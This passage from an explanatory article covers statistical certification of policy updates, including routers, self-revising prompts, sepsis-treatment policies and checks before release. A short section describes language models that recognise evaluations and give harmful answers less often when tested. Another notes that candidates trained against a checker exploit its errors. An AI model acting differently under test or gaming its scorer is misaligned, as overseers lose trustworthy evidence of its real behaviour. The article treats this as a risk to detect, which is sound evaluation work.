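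An e-value updated this way is an e-process, and Ville's inequality applies to it however long the test runs. Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A gambler who starts with one unit and plays fair games has little chance of ever winning the casino's whole capital.

The stake λ has a large effect on power. ZayxShawn uses 0.5, and at that stake wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. The routing candidate won 270 out of 500, or 54%, so its wealth would have fallen almost to zero. If the company had planned for a gain of two points, it would have staked 0.08 and finished with a wealth of about 5. That is too little to certify the candidate at ζ = 0, although the t bound did certify it. With a stake of 0.08, certifying a true gain of two points takes about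 3,700 requests on average, close to the 3,900 that the fixed-size test needs for 80% power.

To allow for the company's tolerance, the tester adds 0.01 to the result of every request, as in the earlier bets, so ties now count too. With λ = 0.12, the 2,000 requests give a final wealth of about 36, so the candidate passes. A company that is unsure which stake to use can divide its starting wealth among several stakes and add up the results, as Wu and colleagues do, but it cannot pick the most successful stake afterwards.

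The threshold of 1/δ is stricter than necessary if the tester commits to a maximum number of observations. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to compute a lower threshold for this case. The tester can still stop early, but the error guarantee may fail if the test runs past the maximum.

An e-process limits the risk over any number of looks at one candidate, but not over any number of candidates. ZayxShawn states that PACE limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. Limiting the risk over the whole series requires candidate k to reach a wealth of 1/δ_k, which is about 3,300 for the tenth candidate on the declining schedule. That takes about 2.7 times as many requests as reaching a wealth of 20.

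PACE still did far better than the usual practice of keeping any change that raises the score. In one experiment, small language models revised their prompts using the same 40 problems each time, and no real improvement was available. Keeping every apparent gain led to 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. Each result is an average over only five runs.

### Reusing one test set

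Collecting fresh data for 20 tests at δ/20 would take 74,000 requests. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead reuse one test set and tell the people or programs that propose candidates only which ones passed. The test set can then influence the next candidate only through past decisions.

Suppose the company tests one candidate per round and has accepted three of the first 19. There are 969 ways in which those three acceptances could have fallen among the 19 rounds. Each possible record leads to a particular next candidate, which would have been the same whatever the test data were. An ordinary test is therefore valid for each record, and the company can divide its risk among all of them. With p acceptances before round t, the level is

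δ / ( t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) )

where C(t − 1, p) counts the possible records. In round 20 after three acceptances, this is about 6 in a billion. Sun and colleagues use a sign test at ζ = 0, but the same argument works for other valid tests. At ζ = 0.01, with a true gain of two points and 80% power, the normal approximation gives about 12,000 requests. The approximation is rough at such an extreme level, but the saving compared with 74,000 is large.

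The method, called REUSE, also did well in an experiment where a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest types. Under competing rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. Its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. However, the guarantee no longer holds if engineers see the candidates' test scores or look at which requests a rejected router failed.

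### How tolerated losses add up

None of these methods stops small permitted losses from accumulating. Suppose each of 20 new routers is exactly one percentage point worse than the one it replaces. Every certificate at ζ = 0.01 is correct, but the success rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, the level the company would get by choosing routes at random.

In drug development this is known as bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software that classifies patients as having a condition or not. They tracked the share of sick patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each proposed version was slightly worse on one measure and improved by a smaller amount on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between versions. An approval rule that compared each version with the latest approved one let both measures fall well below their starting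 levels.

Comparing every version with the original prevents this, but it lets later versions lose any improvement made since. When proposed versions alternated between better and worse, this kind of approval policy performed much like approving everything. Feng and colleagues therefore require each version to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version. As with several objectives, each test can use the full risk level.

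### TAME

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse the same problem for AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions. The name stands for the four choices that define an acceptance rule: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. Tasks fall into categories, and the rule accepts an update only if

measured average gain over the current version ≥ margin

measured score in each category ≥ anchor − η

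The anchor can be the current version's score, the starting version's score, or the best score recorded so far in that category. Hamm and Zhang write the margin as τ. Both η and their τ apply to measured scores, whereas ζ and the required gain in a certificate refer to true performance. If a category score can be off by up to ε and the average gain by up to ν, the rule guarantees a tolerance of ζ = η + 2ε per category and a required gain of their τ minus ν.

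When the anchor is the current version, losses can accumulate even if measurement is perfect. With two categories, η = 0.05 and a margin of 0.005, an update can lower one category by 0.05 and raise the other by 0.06, which raises the average by 0.005. After 16 such updates, the first category has fallen by 0.80, while the average has risen by 0.08.

When the anchor is the starting version, no category can fall more than η + 2ε below its start, however many updates the rule accepts. The rule allows a measured loss of η, and the starting and current scores may each be off by ε. When the anchor is the best recorded score, the same limit applies to the fall from a category's best level. This stricter anchor rejects more updates, including useful ones that lose part of an earlier gain.

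The possible error in a category score is

ε = √( ln(2Km/δ_t) / 2n )

where K is the number of categories, m the number of versions tested, n the number of items per category and δ_t the risk for one decision. With 10 categories, 500 items in each, two versions and δ_t = 0.05, ε is 0.082. If η is 0.01, a category could fall by 17 points.

That figure covers one decision. For 20 decisions at a total risk of 0.05, Hamm and Zhang's guarantee requires δ_t = 0.00125. Then ε is 0.10 and the permitted fall is 21 points, even though the company has used 100,000 test items. Reducing 2ε to one point would take about 207,000 items per category for each decision. The margin would also have to exceed 5.4 points to guarantee that the average rises, so a router with a true gain of two points would almost never pass.

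Reusing the data helps here too. If the company puts all 100,000 items into one set, releases only accept-or-reject decisions and stops after five acceptances, ε drops to 0.036 and the permitted fall is about 8 points instead of 21.

Hamm and Zhang tested the anchors with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that revised a prompt shared by six kinds of arithmetic and reasoning task. Each run had 50 decisions. Without an anchor, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.61 while geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. With the starting version or the best recorded score as the anchor, no category fell that far in any of 30 runs. All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so a check at the end would have missed them, but users would have experienced them during the run.

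This experiment shows the value of checking each category, but it does not show that a fixed anchor helps, because comparing with the current version also prevented every such loss in 15 runs. This is probably because each run accepted only about four updates. The evidence for fixed anchors comes from simulations with 300 decisions per run. When improvements in one category often harmed another, comparing with the current version lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, while comparing with either of the two fixed anchors lost one in under 1%.

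Both sets of results used margins much smaller than the proofs require. In simulations with the full margins, none of 608,743 accepted updates lowered the true average. But with 100 items per category, the rule accepted only one update in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items and moderate conflict between categories, the version anchored to the start achieved 86% of the gain possible with perfect measurement.

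### Limiting how far a policy moves

Instead of accepting or rejecting a new policy, a company can move only part of the way towards it. *Conformal Policy Control* does this by capping how much more often the new policy may take an action than a safe policy does. The deployed policy is proportional to

min( π(a|x), β × π₀(a|x) )

where π₀ is the safe policy. In the two-route example, the baseline uses routes A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the candidate uses 0.4 and 0.6. With β = 1.5, the cap lowers route B's 0.6 to 0.3, and rescaling gives 0.57 and 0.43. At β = 0.5 the result is the baseline, and at β = 3 it is the full candidate.

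The method chooses β from data collected under earlier policies. It starts with the smallest value, reweights the recorded losses to estimate the risk of the capped policy, and adds an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next case. It then raises β until the estimated risk exceeds a limit α, and keeps the last value for which the risk stayed within that limit. The routing company could set α = 0.21, which is the baseline's 20% failure rate plus a tolerance of one percentage point.

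The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the choice of β depends on any single data point. If s were 0.01, the company's limit would rise from 21% to about 21.8%. The proof also assumes exact weights, which the experiments had to approximate.

This is a limit on average risk. If half of all possible datasets led to a policy with a 16% failure rate and half to one with 26%, the average would be 21% and the company would meet its limit. A high-probability bound at δ = 0.05 would not allow that, because the policy would exceed 21% half the time. But that bound doesn't limit the failure rate in the remaining 5% of cases. If the policy failed on every request in those cases, the average failure rate could be as high as 25%.

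Limits on the average failure rate are convenient for repeated updates because the company does not have to divide any risk among the rounds. If the expected failure rate is at most 21% in each of 20 equally long rounds, it is also at most 21% over all 20, but the chance that at least one round goes badly can still be high.

In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences for a synthetic version of a protein engineering problem. Without the cap, over 80% of its later proposals broke the problem's constraints. Caps somewhat above 60% controlled the violation rate and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

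### Limiting risk at every moment

Suppose a hospital's contract says that, at any time, at most 5% of its AI assistant's released answers may fail an automatic check. Meeting that limit on average is not enough. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method designed for this case. The assistant keeps learning, and the method releases an answer only if the assistant's confidence is high enough.

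Each possible confidence threshold has its own e-process, which bets that answers above the threshold fail less often than the limit α. The wealth grows a little with each answer that passes the check and shrinks much more with each one that fails. The method uses the most permissive threshold whose wealth has reached 1/δ_{j,q}, with

δ_{j,q} = 6δ / (π² × |Q| × j²)

This divides the risk equally among the |Q| thresholds and gives less of it to each later period j, since the method can start again when conditions change. With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, a threshold needs a wealth of about 490 in the first period. With the paper's formula for the stakes and α = 0.05, reaching that wealth would take about 2,200 answers, even if none failed.

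With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus an error term at all times. The error term shrinks as more answers are released, so the early guarantee is weaker than the contract. The proof also assumes that failure rates rise as the threshold becomes more permissive and drift only slowly within a period.

The method never exceeded its limit in 480 replayed streams of medical, legal, financial and scientific questions, or in 100 more in which the model was learning. It also stayed within the limit in 160 streams that Khosravi and Huo reordered to simulate sudden changes. However, it released no answers in nine of the 16 reordered settings, although the paper's abstract describes it as usable in every setting.

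## Finding out when a certificate does not hold

The risk level δ covers only sampling error, the chance that the test cases are unrepresentative. It does not cover errors from a test that measures the wrong thing or was run under conditions that no longer apply, and more data does not reduce these errors. Suppose a fault in the routing company's test adds half a point to every candidate's measured gain. A router exactly at the tolerance then passes about 12% of the time with 2,000 requests, 23% with 8,000 and almost always with 200,000, because the margin for sampling error shrinks while the fault stays the same size.

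### An environment that changes

Suppose the candidate gained three points in the first half of the test period and one point in the second. The average is still two points, so the certificate is the same. The drop may be chance, because each half has a standard error of 1.6 points. If it is a trend, the candidate will do one point worse than the baseline in the next period.

Chandak and colleagues (2020) designed a Seldonian algorithm for this case. It estimates how a policy would have performed at each point in the past, fits a trend to those estimates, and certifies the forecast instead of the average. The margin is much wider: a straight line through the company's two halves gives a forecast of −1 point with a standard error of 3.5, and a lower bound of −6.8. The method also assumes smooth change, so its forecast doesn't account for sudden changes such as a product launch next Monday.

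*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that approves or rejects controllers for a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, given a specified mix of normal and stressful conditions. When conditions matched the mix, 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe. Without recalibration, the share rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the mix by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%, still about twice the share under matching conditions.

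A company can look for drift by training on older data and testing on the most recent data. A random split does not reveal it, because both parts contain the same mixture of dates.

### Causes that the log leaves out

Hidden causes of past decisions can't bias the paired test, because both routers handle every request, but they can bias an estimate made from a log of human decisions. Suppose clerks used to choose between two routes, A and B. Half the requests were easy and succeeded 90% of the time on either route, and the other half were hard and succeeded 70% of the time on either route. The clerks could tell which requests were easy but didn't record it, and they sent 80% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones to B. In the log, B succeeds on 86% of requests and A on 74%. A candidate that always uses B therefore appears to gain six points, with a lower bound of +2.7 from 2,000 requests,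 even though its real gain is zero.

The success rates cannot show whether the clerks sorted requests by something the log leaves out. One check is to run the same calculation on something the route cannot affect, such as the length of the customer's message. If the candidate policy appears to change that too, the clerks were using information missing from the log.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a related fault in a study of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A learned policy for choosing anti-clotting drugs appeared to beat the doctors (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard check, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result. Rhee then subtracted the part of each patient's outcome that a model could predict from their condition before treatment. The estimated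 gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

With a perfect evaluation method, the subtraction would not have changed the estimated gain, because both policies start with the same patients and the same amount comes off both scores. The estimate probably changed because the method failed to separate the effect of treatment from how ill the patients already were. The original p-value was also too small, since it was calculated as if 15 overlapping cross-validation runs were independent. Rhee acknowledges that the subtraction may remove some real benefit, but even after correcting for that, the gain is under 3% of the smallest difference that matters to patients. Comparing the estimates with and without the subtraction is an easy check for anyone working from medical records.

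A log can also lose information when someone simplifies it for release. Suppose billing and refund requests are equally common, and the log records both as "payments". The baseline chose between routes A and B at random, and each route succeeded on 80% of payments. A candidate that sends billing to B and refunds to A could succeed on anywhere from 60% to 100% of payments, and a longer log would not narrow that range. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that a log supports an exact comparison only if all the cases merged into one record have the same importance weight. In 24 recommendation tasks, adding up to 64 well-chosen categories per record reduced the remaining ambiguity by a median of 93%.

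### Faults in the log itself

Logged action probabilities can be wrong if, for example, an overloaded route passes requests to another route after the router has recorded its choice. In the earlier two-route example, suppose the log gives the baseline's probability of using route B as 0.2, but the true probability was 0.21. Importance weighting would then put the candidate's success rate at 84.1% instead of 82%, an error twice the company's tolerance.

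The importance weights should average 1, but here they average 1.025. With 2,000 requests, this is only about one standard error too high, so the company would probably not notice it, but with 20,000 it would. Subtracting a guess of 0.8 from each result before weighting, as in the betting example, reduces the error from two points to about 0.1, so it is worth doing even when the log seems sound.

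A broken sensor or an attack can also corrupt records. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that some Seldonian methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. Large weights are one reason. In the ten-decision example, a run that used route B every time had a weight of 59,049. If one of 2,000 records falsely showed such a run succeeding, it would raise the estimated success rate by about 30, although a true success rate cannot exceed 1. Clipping weights at 100 would limit the increase to 0.05.

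In the paired test, no single record can change the gain by more than 0.1 points, but the routing certificate would fail if 12 of the 270 recorded wins were really losses. Any user can calculate this number of errors, then check by hand the records that most affect the result.

### Outcomes scored by a model

Suppose the company replaces human judgment with an automatic checker, which wrongly passes 10% of the baseline's failures and 20% of the candidate's. If both routers actually succeed on 80% of requests, their measured success rates will be 82% for the baseline and 84% for the candidate. Uneven errors like this are likely when the candidate was trained against the same checker, because training rewards whatever the checker passes.

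A language-model certificate can fail when the model that scores the answers is wrong. In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues test on fresh prompts but score the answers with the cost model they used in training, and the risk level δ does not account for that model's errors.

The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of both policies' results without knowing which policy produced each one. Measuring the checker's two-point bias to within a point would take about 2,300 requests, more than the original test used.

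### Tests that a policy can recognise

All the bounds assume that test cases and deployed cases come from the same distribution. For an ordinary router, drawing test requests at random from live traffic is enough to meet this assumption. But language models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently. The assumption can therefore fail even when the test requests match live ones perfectly, because the model also observes signs of the test.

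Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of requests when it detects a test and to 4% otherwise. If it detects 80% of the test cases and never mistakes real use for a test, its measured rate is 1.6%. It looks safer than an older model whose rate is 2% in both testing and real use, but in real use it gives harmful answers twice as often. A larger test of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the 1.6%.

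One sign that a certificate does not hold is a gap between the model's behaviour in the test and its audited live behaviour on similar requests. Before release, a company can look for this gap by running the model on copies of live requests without showing users its outputs. These requests lack the invented names and tidy scenarios that help a model recognise a test. If the model can still tell that it is being tested, the certificate applies only to its behaviour under test.

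### The AI Clinician

A policy for treating sepsis is the best-known example of one that passed a demanding statistical comparison on doubtful grounds. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) presented a policy learned from American intensive care records. The researchers sorted patients into 750 states, divided time into four-hour steps, and allowed 25 combinations of doses. They set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death.

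They built 500 models, estimated each policy's return by weighted importance sampling with a bootstrap, and chose the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. That bound was above the 95% upper bound for the clinicians, so the policy passed even the comparison that Petrik and colleagues considered too strict. On a second database of 79,073 admissions, the median estimates were 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Ignoring discounting, those scores correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. They noted that attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so an estimated reduction in deaths of almost two-thirds should have raised doubts.

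Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had published a warning five months earlier, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of them had also worked on the AI Clinician. They trained a similar policy on the same kind of data. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, so the estimate depended on those 25. Those patients stayed in intensive care for 3.7 time steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. With one of the estimators, the best policy was never to treat anyone, because that policy's score came only from patients who had received neither treatment and were less ill to begin with.

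A bootstrap cannot fix this. If 10% of patients like those 25 die, there is a 7% chance that all 25 survive, and the lower bound on survival would then be 100%.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in the AI Clinician paper's own results, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 models. They argued that a policy could escape evaluation on difficult patients by recommending different treatment from what their doctors gave. They also trained their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

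In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this version used different data and a different model, and that one patient proves little. Both points are fair. They added that their policy chose from treatments doctors often gave, since more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action in two-thirds of states. Agreement at that rate is much too rare for this estimator, because even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would match the policy through 13 decisions.

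They replied that the estimator had scored the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. But that concedes the main criticism, because an estimator that scores each policy on different patients cannot rank them. They acknowledged that their confidence interval might be biased, and defended the bootstrap by citing Thomas and colleagues' 2015 work, among others. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

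Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre behind the project, named a trial in British hospitals as the next step. Most later sepsis policies have not reached a trial. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists at least five whose only evaluation was retrospective. The new steroid-dosing policy in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on past records.

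The estimates still look too good. *Smart Imitator* reports an estimated mortality of 11.87%, give or take 0.01 points, against 21.36% for clinicians. The effective sample size was 860, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the published margin cannot include sampling error.

Some recent studies involve doctors or patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on sepsis cases and compared how well they did with how well they would have done by always following it. The difference matters because a hospital would use the software alongside a doctor. The trial described in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* randomly assigns patients either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid first. The AI Clinician also favoured less fluid and more vasopressors,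 so the trial is relevant to its general advice, but the results cannot certify the policy's individual doses.

### Checks before release

Several of these faults show up if the company runs its whole procedure on cases where it already knows the answer.

The company can start by certifying the baseline against itself. It splits the baseline's requests into two groups at random, calls one group the candidate's, and tests at ζ = 0. Over many splits, about 5% should pass. The split should keep related requests together. If the 2,000 requests were 200 requests repeated ten times, about 30% of splits that keep the copies of each request together would pass. This check doesn't test importance weighting, because a policy compared with itself has weights of exactly 1. For that, the company can use the log to predict the success rate of an older router whose results it knows.

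Passing this check is not enough. Komorowski and colleagues' model predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' own treatment, close to the true 22.5%, but this was little evidence that it was accurate for treatments doctors rarely gave.

The company should therefore also submit a policy it knows to be worse. Random routes succeed on 60% of requests, so a router that copies the baseline but sends one request in 20 to a random route loses exactly one percentage point. This router should pass at ζ = 0.01 at most 5% of the time. In medicine, the obvious bad policy is to withhold all treatment, and if an estimator gives that policy a good score, none of its other scores should be trusted.

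To check coverage, the company builds a simulator in which it knows the true gain, sets that gain just below −ζ, and generates 1,000 datasets. On each dataset, it repeats everything it did with the real data, including selecting the candidate. About 50 certificates should be wrong, and more than 65 would be hard to explain by chance. The simulator should include the problems the company fears, such as rare large losses, because the bound will always pass the test if the simulator shares its assumptions.

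The last check is to find how large a shift would overturn the result. The routing candidate's lower bound is +0.16 points and the tolerance is one point, so the certificate fails if deployment lowers the gain by more than 1.16 points. Suppose the candidate is ten points worse than the baseline in a language that makes up 5% of the test requests. The certificate would fail if that share rose to about 14%. The company can judge whether such a rise is likely and monitor the language's share of requests.

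Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, build such an allowance into the test. A language model writes rules for ordering stock, and the method replays each rule on past demand. The allowance, ξ, is the largest difference they expect between a rule's average gain in the replay and in later use. A new rule must have a lower bound of at least ξ against a reference policy, and if no rule reaches it, the reference policy stays. With a tolerance, the condition becomes

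lower bound on the measured gain ≥ ξ − ζ

Huang and colleagues suggest estimating the allowance ξ from the errors in past replays. If the routing company's earlier test results had been off by up to 0.8 points, the candidate would need a lower bound of −0.2, and would pass. With this allowance, an 80% chance of certifying a true gain of two points takes about 3,200 requests instead of 1,700. The guarantee also depends on ξ being large enough, and past errors cannot establish that for a change unlike earlier ones. Even so, stating an allowance is better than the usual practice of setting it to zero.

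### Release in stages

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends moving from replay and simulation to silent running, then limited use, then a controlled trial. For the routing company, silent running exposes missing inputs and strange choices before the candidate affects any customers. The company can then send the candidate 1% of requests for a few days to catch gross failures.

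Next it should divide requests evenly and at random between the two routers for a week. With 50,000 requests a week, the estimated difference between them would have a standard error of 0.36 points. Keeping only 5% of requests on the baseline would give a standard error of 0.41 points after four weeks, and would expose far more customers to the candidate. If the candidate is two points worse, the even split has about an 86% chance of showing that the loss exceeds one point.

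After that, the candidate can take 95% of requests. The remaining 5%, chosen at random, should stay with the baseline for as long as the certificate matters. Comparing the candidate with last year's 80% would be misleading, because requests may have become harder for both routers. The comparison between the two routers should use the same outcome and ζ as the certificate.

The company needs to decide in advance when it will return to the baseline. It could return once the data show a loss greater than ζ. A stricter rule is to return whenever the data no longer show that the loss is within ζ. After four weeks with 5% held back, the stricter rule would remove a router exactly as good as the baseline about 21% of the time. That is acceptable where switching back is easy and a bad policy does serious harm, but the first rule is enough for the routing company. The company will look at the results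 every week, so either rule needs a test that allows repeated checks, such as an e-process.

Some events, such as a broken log or a sudden collapse in the success rate, should trigger a return to the old router without any test. Zhao also recommends monitoring results by subgroup, how often staff override the system, and the mix of actions it takes. These can change before the average outcome does. Returning is possible only if the old router still works, and the 5% of requests it keeps handling will show whether it does.

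### What a certificate should report

- The exact versions of both policies, and the conditions and dates the data cover.
- The outcome, who or what scored it, and how often that score agreed with a human check.
- The tolerance in real units, such as 10 extra failures per 1,000 requests, with the reason for it and the date the company fixed it.
- The risk level, and whether the certificate is frequentist or Bayesian. A Bayesian certificate also needs its prior, and the probability of an acceptable result before the test.
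- The lower bound itself, the formula behind it and that formula's assumptions.
- The number of test cases. For logged data, also the effective sample size, the average weight and the source of the action probabilities.
- How many candidates the company tested, how often it looked at the results, and how it divided δ among them.
- The results for the baseline against itself, for the deliberately worse policy and for simulated coverage.
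- The allowance for a difference between test and deployment, and the smallest shift that would overturn the result.
- The date or event that ends the certificate, the rule for going back, and the person who can order it.
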